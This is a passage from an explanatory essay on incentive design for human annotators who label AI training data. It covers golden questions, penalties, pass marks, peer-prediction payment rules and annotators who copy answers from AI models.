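Weighting by accuracy also concentrates influence. Suppose 100 annotators start with equal weights in Hao and Duan's scheme, and one has an average squared error of 0.15 while each of the others has 0.25. With the recommended setting for 100 rounds, the best annotator's share of the weight rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent. This improves the average as long as that person stays honest, but each lie they tell would move the average about eight times as far.

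### Groups and outside organisers

Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators share a political view, and each would pay $1,000 to turn the model completely towards it. If they all lie on all 50 of their labels, the model moves by 5 percentage points. Each of them gains $50 and bears a lying cost of $15, for a net gain of $35. But a member's own lies contribute only $1 of that $50, which is less than the $15 lying cost. Each would therefore rather stay honest and let the others lie, so the plan fails unless members can check on one another.

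An outside organiser can solve this problem by paying annotators to lie. At 35 cents each, slightly more than the lying cost, 2,500 false labels cost $875. For a company or government that would pay $1 million to turn the model completely, a shift of 5 points is worth $50,000. An organiser may therefore be able to buy false labels cheaply even from annotators whose reluctance to lie easily outweighs their own interest in the model, although it would need to verify the labels, and some people might refuse at any price.

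### People who think the lie is right

Some annotators may want to change the model to benefit other people. If someone believes that a false label will protect 100 million users, and values the protection at a tenth of a cent per user, $G$ is $100,000. In a pool of 1,000 annotators, each false label is then worth $2 to that person. Such a person has more reason to lie when the model has more users, although a larger pool reduces the influence of each label.

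A person who thinks the lie is justified may also feel little guilt, or may feel worse about telling the truth. If the lying cost $c$ is zero or negative, any influence makes lying worthwhile, however large the pool. A large pool still limits the damage, since someone who lies on 50 labels out of 50,000 moves the model by a tenth of a percentage point.

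## Penalties based on questions with known answers

When thousands of people label answers, each has little to gain by steering the model but can still save time by not reading them. To discourage this, a developer can mix in *golden questions*, items whose answers it already knows, and penalise annotators who get them wrong. If annotators cannot tell which items are golden, they have to treat every item as a possible check.

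### The deterrence condition

Let $s$ be what an annotator gains from each false answer, $g$ the share of items that are golden, $d$ the chance that a false answer to a golden question fails, and $L$ the loss from failing one. If the annotator cares only about money and honest answers never fail, honesty pays when

$$g\,d\,L \ge s.$$

Suppose skipping the reading saves 50 cents an item, 5 percent of items are golden, and a false answer fails 90 percent of the time. The loss then has to be at least $0.50 / (0.05 × 0.9), or about $11. A failure rate of 90 percent is plausible if annotators choose among ten categories, because a random guess is wrong nine times in ten. If they compare two responses, a random click fails only half the time, so the loss has to be at least $20.

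| Share of golden questions | Loss needed if false answers fail 90% of the time | Loss needed if they fail 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $27.78 | $50.00 |
| 5% | $11.11 | $20.00 |
| 10% | $5.56 | $10.00 |
| 20% | $2.78 | $5.00 |

Using more golden questions allows smaller penalties, but the developer then pays for more answers it already knows. If it pays 75 cents per item, increasing the share of golden questions from 5 to 20 percent raises the cost of a useful label from 79 to 94 cents.

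Even careful annotators fail with some probability $e$, so being careful only reduces the chance of a penalty from $d$ to $e$, and the condition becomes $g(d - e)L \ge s$. If $e$ is 10 percent, the $11 penalty has to rise to $12.50. Careful annotators then lose about 6 cents an item on average, which the developer has to add to their pay to keep them.

An aversion to lying reduces the penalty needed. An annotator who would give up 30 cents to avoid a false answer gains only 20 cents from one, so a loss of $4.44 is enough to deter it. This assumes that the penalty does not weaken the aversion, in the way the day-care fine seems to have weakened parents' reluctance to arrive late.

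### What an annotator has to lose

At 75 cents an item, $11 is the pay for 15 items. A developer cannot normally send an annotator a bill, so the most it can take is what it still owes them. If it deducts the same amount for every failed question, and an annotator who fails them all loses everything, the amount at risk averages out at the pay per item, $w$. Replacing $gL$ with $w$ in the deterrence condition gives

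$$d\,w \ge s.$$

The comparison does not depend on the share of golden questions. With ten categories, 0.9 × 75 cents is 67.5 cents, which exceeds the 50 cents saved. With two responses, 0.5 × 75 cents is only 37.5 cents, so deductions of this kind will not deter random clicking, however many golden questions the developer uses.

The threat of losing future work can be much stronger. In this example, an honest annotator earns 25 cents more per item than their time is worth to them. If they expect to label another 1,000 items, a ban costs them $250. Failed checks can also lower a worker's approval rate on the platform, as Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) point out in *All That Glitters is Gold*, and a low rate may keep the worker from getting jobs with other employers.

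However, a person loses nothing from a ban if they can find equally good work elsewhere, if they can open a new account, or if their project ends tomorrow. A ban therefore works best when the developer pays more than the annotator could earn elsewhere and offers work that lasts. But an honest person who is banned by mistake also loses more when the job is more valuable.

### Catching some of the liars

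Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if every lie has some chance of detection, however small, a designer who can make large enough payments can achieve any choice function. In their model, a detected liar still gets the outcome that goes with the false report, but loses the payment and may have to pay a fine. Suppose a lie is worth $5 and the designer detects it one time in a hundred. With a payment of $p$ for an apparently honest report, a liar expects $5 + 0.99p$ and an honest person gets $p$, so lying gains nothing once $p$ reaches $500. No fine is necessary, because losing the $500 payment has the same effect.

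The designer has to pay that $500 to everyone who is honest, though. Ball and Kattwinkel note that unlimited punishments would make imperfect checks almost as good as perfect ones, but when they apply their model to a seller and a buyer, the buyer can leave at any time without owing anything. The worst penalty is then exclusion. If an honest person gains $U$ and an undetected liar gains $V$, honesty is the better choice only if the chance of escaping detection is at most $U/V$. An honest annotator in the running example nets 25 cents an item and a random clicker nets 75, so the developer would have to catch at least two-thirds of those who click randomly through a batch. A deposit paid in advance would increase the penalty, but few annotators would pay one to get piecework.

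Weak checks can still be useful under this limit. In Ball and Kattwinkel's pricing model, as the tests improve from useless to perfect, the seller's best mechanism moves gradually from the standard mechanism to one that captures the whole gain from trade. The designer can also choose the test after hearing what a person claims. An ideal test for a claim gives people who make it truthfully the highest chance of passing and everyone else the highest chance of failing. A developer could therefore give golden questions about medicine to annotators who say they are doctors.

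Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, consider a designer who has too little checking equipment for everyone, such as a few GPS loggers for a larger group of people. Spreading checks evenly may then be a mistake. Suppose an annotator can lose at most $6 for failing a golden question, and false answers fail 90 percent of the time. If 5 percent of each annotator's questions are golden, the expected penalty for a false answer is 27 cents, less than the 50 cents it saves. Giving half the annotators a golden share of 10 percent and the others none uses the same number of golden questions but raises the expected penalty for the first half to 54 cents, which is enough to deter them.

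### Pass marks and honest mistakes

Both the theorem about large payments and the pricing model assume that honest people never fail. But if an honest annotator has a 90 percent chance of matching the answer key on each question, a developer that required a perfect score on 20 questions would reject that annotator about 88 percent of the time.

The table compares pass marks on 20 golden questions with two possible answers each, assuming that annotators match the key 90 percent of the time when they read an item and 50 percent when they do not.

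| Correct answers needed | Reads everything | Reads four items in five | Reads half | Reads nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 68% | 27% | 4% | 0.02% |
| 17 | 87% | 50% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 96% | 72% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 14 | 99.8% | 95% | 61% | 6% |

A pass mark makes better use of limited pay than separate deductions do. If annotators lose all their pay for scoring below 16, someone who reads nothing will almost certainly lose it, while a careful reader will keep it 96 percent of the time. This makes random clicking unprofitable even when each question has only two possible answers.

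The mark of 14 corresponds to 70 percent, the default on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. Careful annotators hardly ever fail at this mark, but it gives them little reason to stay careful. Skipping a fifth of the items saves them an average of 10 cents an item and lowers their chance of passing by only 5 percentage points, which costs about 4 cents an item when 75 cents an item is at stake. At a mark of 17, the same shortcut costs 27 cents an item, more than it saves, but 13 percent of careful annotators fail.

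Someone who reads four items in five agrees with the key 82 percent of the time. An annotator who reads everything might also agree only 82 percent of the time, because their dialect, culture or politics differ from those of the person who wrote the key. With a pass mark of 17, half of these honest annotators would fail. Using more golden questions doesn't help them. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 86, about 93 percent of those who agree 90 percent of the time would pass, but only about 18 percent of those who agree 82 percent of the time would, whatever their reason for disagreeing.

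This risk matters most when annotators are supposed to represent the public. The developer can reduce it by dropping golden questions on which careful annotators disagree, and by letting people explain a failed answer before they lose money or work.

### A bonus for good enough work

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a model centred on annotators' temptation to do only enough to pass. The developer pays a base wage and adds a bonus if an annotator's answers to $n$ golden questions suggest sufficient effort. Effort could mean, for example, the share of items the annotator judges properly instead of labelling at random. The developer cannot see effort, so it finds the level that makes the observed answers most likely and compares this estimate with a pass mark.

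If effort were fixed at some level above the mark, the chance of missing the bonus would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. But annotators know that a longer test measures their effort more accurately, so they can work closer to the mark and still expect to pass. Where golden answers produce normally distributed quality scores with a standard deviation of 1, the annotator chooses effort $\theta$ so that

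$$W_b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\;e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = E'(\theta).$$

The left side is the increase in the expected bonus from a little more effort, and the right side is the cost of that effort. Here $W_b$ is the bonus and $\tau$ is the pass mark. The solution exceeds the pass mark by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. The table gives an invented case in which the bonus is about 2.5 times the cost of one more unit of effort.

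| Golden questions | Distance above the pass mark | Chance of missing the bonus | The same chance if effort stayed 0.36 above the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | almost zero |

A developer that wants a particular level of effort has to raise the pass mark towards that level as it adds questions. Liu and colleagues prove that some contract of this type produces the desired effort while the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, and show that no such contract can guarantee a faster rate. At that rate, going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

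The variance costs the developer money because annotators in the model dislike risk and want compensation for an uncertain bonus. If they cared only about their average pay, a single golden question would be enough. The developer does worse than it would if it controlled effort directly, and this shortfall shrinks at the same rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Paying a small amount for each golden answer, with no pass mark, reduces the shortfall faster, in proportion to $1/n$. Liu and colleagues still argue for the bonus because it gives the developer clearer control over how hard annotators work.

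### Finding golden questions with a reward model

In Liu and colleagues' model, good golden questions have nearly certain answers, because otherwise a wrong answer may reflect a different opinion. They also look like the other items, because annotators who recognise them may make an effort only on those. The paper recommends using a few dozen to a hundred golden questions, which would take experts a long time to write. Liu and colleagues instead use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer each response, and select the comparisons where this probability is furthest from 50 percent. They tested the reward model on the tenth of comparisons with the most certain predictions, and its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. They suggest that experts then review the selection.

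This makes golden questions cheap to produce but limits what they can detect. A comparison that is easy for a reward model is probably easy for a chatbot too, so an annotator who pastes in an AI's choices will tend to pass. And since the reward model was trained on earlier labels, the developer may penalise new annotators for disagreeing with earlier ones.

Liu and colleagues tested their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of which were golden. For half of the participants, the golden questions looked like the other seven. The rest saw the same two golden comparisons with an added instruction on which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus of half the base payment by getting both golden questions right. The table shows how often people chose the expected response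 in the seven non-golden comparisons.

| Type of golden question | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Told people which response to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types helped to identify the more accurate annotators, and the disguised type appeared to work better. But the gaps differ by only 4 points, and a single comparison changes one person's score by 14 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. One of the added sentences also told people to select the plainly less safe response, so someone who judged safety carefully but overlooked the sentence would have failed.

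The experiment does not show whether the bonus made anyone work harder, because both groups were offered the same bonus. People who failed may have been less able or less careful from the start. An experiment on incentives would have to vary the bonus at random and compare accuracy on the ordinary items. The results also do not apply to difficult judgements, because Liu and colleagues chose seven ordinary comparisons with fairly clear answers.

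### Known answers to unclear questions

Developers need human judgement most in unclear cases, where they lack reliable answers to check it against. Liu and colleagues give examples of comparisons with no certain answer, including one between two histories of the bed and another between two lists of tips for attending a seminar. A developer that used these as golden questions would penalise people for their taste.

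If all the golden questions have obvious answers, an annotator can skim each item, answer the obvious ones correctly and click at random on the rest. Suppose skimming saves 40 of the 50 cents and makes the annotator only 2 percentage points more likely to fail a golden question. If 5 percent of the questions are golden, the penalty for failing one would have to be $400 to deter skimming. The careful saboteur described earlier can likewise escape the penalty by lying only in the close comparisons.

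The theorem about large payments does not cover these lies, because it requires every lie to have some chance of being detected. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the usual limits still apply to undetectable lies, and that small undetectable lies can do as much damage as large ones. In voting without payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds even if a voter can lie only by swapping two neighbouring candidates in their ranking. A developer that used annotators' rankings as votes and insisted on a truthful rule would therefore gain nothing from checks that caught every lie except such swaps.

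Clear golden questions can still deter people from clicking without reading anything, and an annotator has to read some of the text to learn which items are clear. When an item is unclear, a developer can make skimming harder by adding a question that has a definite answer. Checco and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in which answering the checkable part correctly takes as much effort as doing the whole task. For example, annotators could choose the better history of the bed and say which response mentions adjustable beds only in connection with the twentieth century. A correct answer would show that they had read the texts, unless a chatbot answered for them.

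Another approach uses unclear items without needing an answer to any of them. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider ordinary users who compare two responses to their own questions. The developer cannot plant golden questions there, because it does not control what users ask. Cai and Li propose taking the two responses from different models, one better than the other. If attentive people prefer the better model a share $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

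$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $\mu$ is 70 percent, a fully attentive user chooses the better model 70 percent of the time, a half-attentive one 60 percent and a random clicker 50 percent. The developer can estimate $\mu$ by having experts label a few dozen comparisons and then discard labels from users who seem inattentive.

This method needs many labels per person, because over 50 comparisons chance alone typically moves a user's share by about 7 points in either direction. The simplest version also assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's style looks inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their questions into account when this assumption fails. Discarding a careful user's labels wastes information, but using the same estimate to cut an annotator's pay would punish them for an honest preference.

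### When workers recognise the golden questions

Because golden questions are expensive to write, developers reuse them. Checco and colleagues show how workers could exploit this. Each worker installs a browser extension that turns every question into a short code and sends it to a shared server, which counts how often each code appears. A question whose code appears unusually often is probably golden. Similar questions get similar codes, so small changes to the wording don't hide a golden question. The codes don't reveal the worker's identity or the text of the question.

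Checco and colleagues model a job with CrowdFlower's default settings. It has 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 golden ones. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten golden questions, then gets pages that each have nine ordinary questions and one golden one. If each worker completes four of these pages, the job needs about 167 workers, and each golden question appears about 23 times, compared with three times for an ordinary question.

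Golden questions are much harder to recognise when there are more of them. In the model, if they make up more than 16 percent of the set and workers answer 30 questions each on average, the chance of recognising one is still below 20 percent when a quarter of the work is complete. The developer would need nearly 800 golden questions to show each one only three times, like the ordinary questions. Experts could hardly write that many for a job with 2,000 ordinary questions, but a reward model could help to select them. The developer could also shorten the opening quiz, which causes most of the repetition.

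Workers' ability to recognize golden questions may do less harm than the deterrence condition implies. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020), workers who could see which questions were probably golden spent longer on those but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. People who cared only about money would have neglected the others. However, these workers had not sought a way to cheat, and people who install a tool to detect golden questions may behave worse.

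Some developers label golden questions openly and use them for feedback. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* studies this for tasks such as marking objects in images, where the result depends on how much care a worker takes. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than doing only one, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. The best version adjusted the testing as workers progressed and had several levels of consequences. Visible questions can teach annotators what the developer wants and remind them that someone checks their work, but hidden ones are necessary to deter anyone who would be careful only on questions they know are checked.

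## Payments based on other annotators' answers

Golden questions cannot cover items without a clear answer, but a developer can still compare what different people say about them. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that do this. An annotator's score depends on their own label and on the labels that other annotators, their *peers*, give to the same item or a related one. Under a good rule, someone who expects honest peers gets the highest average score by being honest too. The cost of a false report is then the drop in the expected score:

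$$c(t, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(t, r') \mid t\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S(r, r') \mid t\big],$$

where $S(r, r')$ is the score for reporting $r$ when the peer reports $r'$. Lying has a cost here only because an annotator's own judgement is evidence of what the peer will say. The cost also depends on the peer being honest, so there may be other equilibria in which everybody lies.

### Treating a report as a forecast

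Paying people for agreeing, the obvious rule, discourages unusual reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example with a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85 percent of the time if the quality is high and 45 percent of the time if it is low. Someone who has had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of a good one, so they would report a good experience if they were paid for agreeing with that buyer.

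Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a forecast of the peer's report. The developer works out that a buyer who reports "bad" should expect the peer to say "good" with a probability of 54 percent, and that a buyer who reports "good" should expect this with a probability of 71 percent. It then applies a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the peer actually said. After a bad experience, the expected scores are:

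- for reporting "bad", $0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69$
- for reporting "good", $0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75$

The lie costs about 0.06 points, or 60 cents if a point is worth $10. The developer can add a fixed sum to offset the negative scores. It can also raise the value of each point until the lie costs more than any bribe or other outside gain up to a chosen size.

Raters do not have to calculate anything, but they have to trust the developer's calculations. The developer needs to know how different people's reports are related, and may be able to estimate this from past ratings. It also has to ask about everything that helps a rater predict the peer's report. Miller and colleagues mention an economist on a mixed panel who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the panel asks only for an overall rating, the economist may do better by moving that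 rating towards the guess. Asking for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view would reduce the problem.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) does not require the developer to know these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for answer $k$ is

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

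where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Answers therefore score well if they are more common than people expected.

This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do. Suppose many buyers answer honestly in Miller and colleagues' example. If the product is of low quality, 55 percent say "bad" but the average prediction is 37 percent, so "bad" scores 0.38 and "good" scores −0.30. If the quality is high, "bad" scores −0.73 and "good" scores 0.22. A buyer who had a bad experience thinks low quality is 79 percent likely, so they expect to score 0.15 by saying "bad" and −0.19 by saying "good", even though they think most other buyers will say "good".

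Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, point out that the proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents. The proof also shows only that no other equilibrium pays more than honesty, and some may pay the same. Later versions work with small groups, but annotators still have to make a prediction as well as a judgement.

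### A bonus and a penalty

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, ask for no predictions and need only a few labels per item, but each annotator has to label several items. Annotators earn a bonus for agreeing with a peer about an item, minus the agreement one would expect from how often the two of them use each label. In a simple version of the rule, annotator $i$'s score on item $q$ is

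$$\mathbf{1}[r_i(q) = r_j(q)] - \mathbf{1}[r_i(q) = r_j(q')],$$

where $j$ is the peer, $q'$ is a different item, and each bracket counts as 1 if the labels match and 0 if they do not.

Suppose 80 percent of a model's answers are safe, and two annotators who read carefully each label 90 percent of answers correctly. Their labels for the same answer then have these probabilities:

| | Peer says "safe" | Peer says "unsafe" |
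|---|---|---|
| **Annotator says "safe"** | 65% | 9% |
| **Annotator says "unsafe"** | 9% | 17% |

Two honest annotators agree about the same answer 82 percent of the time. Each says "safe" 74 percent of the time, so their labels for two different answers match $0.74^2 + 0.26^2$, or 61.5 percent, of the time. An honest annotator's average score is therefore 0.82 − 0.615, or 0.205. Someone who always says "safe" matches an honest peer 74 percent of the time whether the answers are the same or different, and so averages zero, as does someone who labels at random.

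The cost of a lie depends on which label the annotator believes is true. An annotator who thinks an answer is unsafe expects the peer to agree 65 percent of the time, and to say "unsafe" about a different answer 26 percent of the time. The annotator therefore expects to earn 0.39 on average by answering honestly and to lose 0.39 by lying, so a lie costs 0.79 (calculated from unrounded values). For an annotator who thinks an answer is safe, a lie costs only 0.28. The rule therefore penalizes lying more when the annotator believes the rarer label is true, which is the label people would tend to avoid if they were paid only for agreeing.

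The bonus and penalty also make effort cheaper to reward. In the earlier example, reading cost an annotator $1.00 an item. If the developer paid only for agreement, reading would raise the chance of payment from 74 to 82 percent. The developer would have to pay $12.50 for each agreement to cover the cost of reading, and careful annotators would earn an average of $10.25 an item. With the bonus and penalty, each point would have to be worth $4.88, and careful annotators would earn an average of $1.00 an item.

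Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful reading and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. They assume that each item has a correct answer and that an annotator who makes an effort finds it at least half the time.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, give one explanation for why peer prediction, the truth serum and the bonus-and-penalty rule all work. Each pays people for how much information their reports carry about other people's reports. Changing a report without learning anything new can reduce that information but cannot increase it.

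### Paying for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats items as interchangeable until somebody looks at them. This doesn't suit comparisons, because someone who prefers answer A to B, and B to C, will probably also prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this connection in *Carrot and Stick* to decide which peers' answers count towards the bonus and which towards the penalty.

Suppose a model has given three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Ruth compares A with B, Omar compares C with B, and Jan compares C with A. If Ruth chooses A, she earns a bonus when Omar chooses C and pays a penalty when Jan chooses C. If she chooses B, she earns the bonus when Omar also chooses B and pays the penalty when Jan chooses A.

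If Ruth really prefers A, she has some evidence that A is good and B is bad. She has not seen C, but she should expect it to be more likely to beat B than to beat A. For example, suppose that all six rankings of the three answers are equally likely, and that annotators choose the better of two answers 75 percent of the time when the two are next to each other in the ranking, and 90 percent of the time when they are the best and the worst. Given her preference for A, Ruth expects Omar to choose C over B 59 percent of the time and Jan to choose C over A 41 percent of the time. If the bonus and the penalty are $1 each, she expects to gain 18 cents by choosing A and to lose 18 cents by choosing B, so lying costs her about 37 cents.

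The proof assumes *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C more reliably than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, has this property. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium in which anyone would earn less by lying. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everybody uses the same strategy, except one where they all report the opposite of what they think, which pays the same.

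Each annotator has to judge only one pair, but the developer may need extra comparisons so that everyone has suitable peers. Chen and colleagues give a construction that needs at most six times as many pairs as the developer wanted. In practice the increase could be much smaller, since developers often already collect several answers to a prompt and compare them.

Chen and colleagues also applied the rule to the preferences of 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75 percent would have earned a positive payment from their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. A person who answered at random while the others were honest would have earned less. But nobody was paid under the rule, so the test shows only that real preferences have roughly the structure the rule requires. To limit conflicts between people's preferences, the researchers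 had chosen a fairly uniform group: women aged 30 to 49 from similar parts of Japan who had taken their time over the ranking.

The same method works whenever an annotator is more likely to agree with one peer than with another. Chen and colleagues extend it to social networks, using friends' answers to calculate the bonus and strangers' answers to calculate the penalty. They tested this on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, using data on whether each person listened to Lady Gaga. More than 76 percent of users would have earned a positive payment by answering honestly.

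### When everyone agrees to lie

Many peer-prediction rules also have *uninformative equilibria*, in which people's reports don't depend on what they think. Suppose every buyer in Miller and colleagues' example always reports "good". Each then scores $\ln 0.71 = -0.34$, more than the −0.63 that honest buyers average. This is an equilibrium because nobody gains by reporting "bad" while the others report "good".

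*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to adjust the scores so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. The method is for questions with two possible answers, one more common than the other, and requires the developer to know the probabilities. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule requires the developer to know less and pays nothing on average for uninformative reports.

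In a *relabelling equilibrium*, all the annotators read carefully but swap the labels, answering "safe" when they think the answer is "unsafe" and the reverse. They agree exactly as often as honest annotators would, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them the same.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule can always pay strictly more for honesty than for such a swap unless the developer knows something in advance about the true answers. Suppose honest annotators would say "safe" 74 percent of the time in one batch, and a second batch is its mirror image. Honest labels for the first batch look exactly like swapped labels for the second, so they must earn the same. A rule that paid more for honesty than for swapping in the first batch would therefore pay less for it in the second. They also design a mechanism that reaches this limit, paying the same for honesty as for relabelling and strictly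 more than for any other equilibrium in which everybody uses the same strategy.

They call relabelling equilibria unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination. A dislike of lying gives another reason to doubt that annotators would choose one. This is an inference from the payments, since these models do not include a cost of lying. If honesty and swapping earn the same money, and each false label causes an annotator discomfort equivalent to losing 30 cents, then everyone is 30 cents a label better off when they are all honest, so they have no reason to organise a swap.

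However, a small lying cost would not stop a swap that had already begun. An annotator who reported honestly while everyone else swapped would average −0.205 points a label instead of 0.205. At $4.88 a point, the annotator would lose $2.00 a label, far more than the 30-cent lying cost. Lying aversion thus helps annotators settle on honesty but does not give full implementation.

Lying costs affect uninformative equilibria differently. If every peer always says "safe", Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays an average of zero for either label. An annotator who has read an answer and thinks it unsafe therefore loses nothing on average by saying so, and even a very slight dislike of lying is enough to make them report it. As with the mechanisms for partially honest people, this works only once the annotator has formed a judgement.

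Dasgupta and Ghosh find that a few reliable people can help. If each item has even a small chance of having a trusted annotator who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, careful, honest work is "essentially the only equilibrium", even if the developer does not know who the trusted annotators are. Dasgupta and Ghosh presumably say "essentially" because a universal swap would still pay as long as most peers took part. People who refuse to lie at any price could be the trusted annotators. But if only one peer in ten is honest and the rest always say "safe", a point has to be worth about $49 to make reading worthwhile. Careful annotators would then average $10 an item once everyone was honest. A developer could probably get the same effect more cheaply by adding some golden questions, which would also reveal a swap.

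### Bonuses with a pass mark

Under the rules described so far, annotators get the highest average score by answering honestly. That is enough to encourage honesty if pay is proportional to the score, but many employers prefer to give a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a bonus can make lying worthwhile.

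One of the rules they examine pays for agreement on a label in inverse proportion to how common the label is. In the example with safe and unsafe answers, agreeing on "unsafe" earns 3.8 points and agreeing on "safe" earns 1.4. Honest annotators average 1.5 points, while someone who always says "unsafe" averages 1. But honest annotators get the top score on an item only 17 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for someone who always says "unsafe", so a bonus for top scores on single items would reward lying.

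Zhang and colleagues want honesty to maximize an annotator's chance of reaching any given score. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score, whatever their attitude to risk. One way to achieve this is to convert the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize, which Miller and colleagues had already suggested for people who dislike risk. But a single lottery adds so much luck that an annotator's pay is a poor measure of how carefully they worked. Dividing the items into groups and holding a lottery for each recovers some of the lost precision.

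Zhang and colleagues' own rule, *enforced agreement*, sets in advance how many times each label should appear. Suppose the target for 100 answers is 74 "safe" and 26 "unsafe". If an annotator says "safe" 84 times, the developer flips ten of those labels at random before counting agreements with the peer. Annotators then gain nothing by overusing the common label. An honest annotator whose batch contains more safe answers than usual also has some labels flipped, but would do no better by choosing which ones to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score when there are two labels and annotators' judgements are positively related. The guarantee does not extend to three or more labels.

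In simulations based on real labelling data, 50 annotators each judged 50 of 500 items, and those in roughly the top quarter earned a bonus. Enforced agreement needed a smaller total budget to produce a given level of effort than the other rules tested, including those that paid in proportion to the score, and its advantage was greater when the developer wanted more effort. The simulated annotators always chose the effort that maximised their own gain, so the simulations did not test whether real annotators would understand the rule.

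### Honest annotators with unusual opinions

Peer prediction can deal with someone who expects to be in the minority on a particular item, such as the buyer with a bad experience. It has more trouble with people who know their tastes differ from everyone else's, because they can infer from their own opinion that their peers will probably disagree.

Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer formal answers and 20 percent prefer chatty ones. Each annotator follows their own taste 90 percent of the time, and the two kinds of answer appear in random order, so labels for different items match half the time. Under the bonus-and-penalty rule, an honest annotator who likes formal answers agrees with a random peer 69 percent of the time and averages 0.19 points. An honest annotator who likes chatty answers agrees only 31 percent of the time and averages −0.19. This person could average 0.19 by pretending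 to like formal answers. At $4.88 a point, lying would earn them almost $1.90 more per label, so the cost of lying is now negative.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their proof assumes that everyone's preferences follow the same pattern, which they consider reasonable for the quality of language models' answers but not for political opinions. In their example, some phone buyers want the newest technology, while others want something cheap and easy to use. A buyer from one group may do better by lying if the payment depends on the answers of two buyers from the other group.

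Miller and colleagues suggest modelling different types of rater explicitly. In the example above, a developer could compare people who like chatty answers only with one another. They would then agree 82 percent of the time and average 0.32 points, the same as the majority within its own group. But the developer would have to know who belongs to which group, perhaps from earlier ratings, and a small group may not have enough peers for each item. If annotators stated their own group, some might choose the one that was easiest to imitate. If nobody can identify the groups, a developer that wants minority views should probably not tie pay to agreement.

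### Annotators who use the same AI model

Annotators can now agree without effort or coordination, because several of them can paste in answers from the same AI model. Suppose two such annotators agree 95 percent of the time on the same comparison and 50 percent of the time on different ones. Each averages 0.45 points, the difference between the two rates. Two careful annotators who agree 82 percent of the time on the same comparison, and also 50 percent on different ones, average 0.32 points, so the rule pays them less than the two who copied.

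In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the developer also label the items with an AI model. The developer then sorts the items by the model's label and applies the bonus and the penalty only within each group. In the group of comparisons where the model prefers the answer on the left, annotators who copy from a similar model choose that answer nearly every time. They therefore match each other about as often on different items as on the same item, and score close to zero.

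Careful people might choose the left-hand answer for 70 percent of these items, but they tend to choose the right-hand answer for the same ones. If they agree 72 percent of the time on the same item and 58 percent of the time on different items, they average 0.14 points, the difference between the two rates. The score measures what people's judgements add to the model's, which is what a developer wants to buy.

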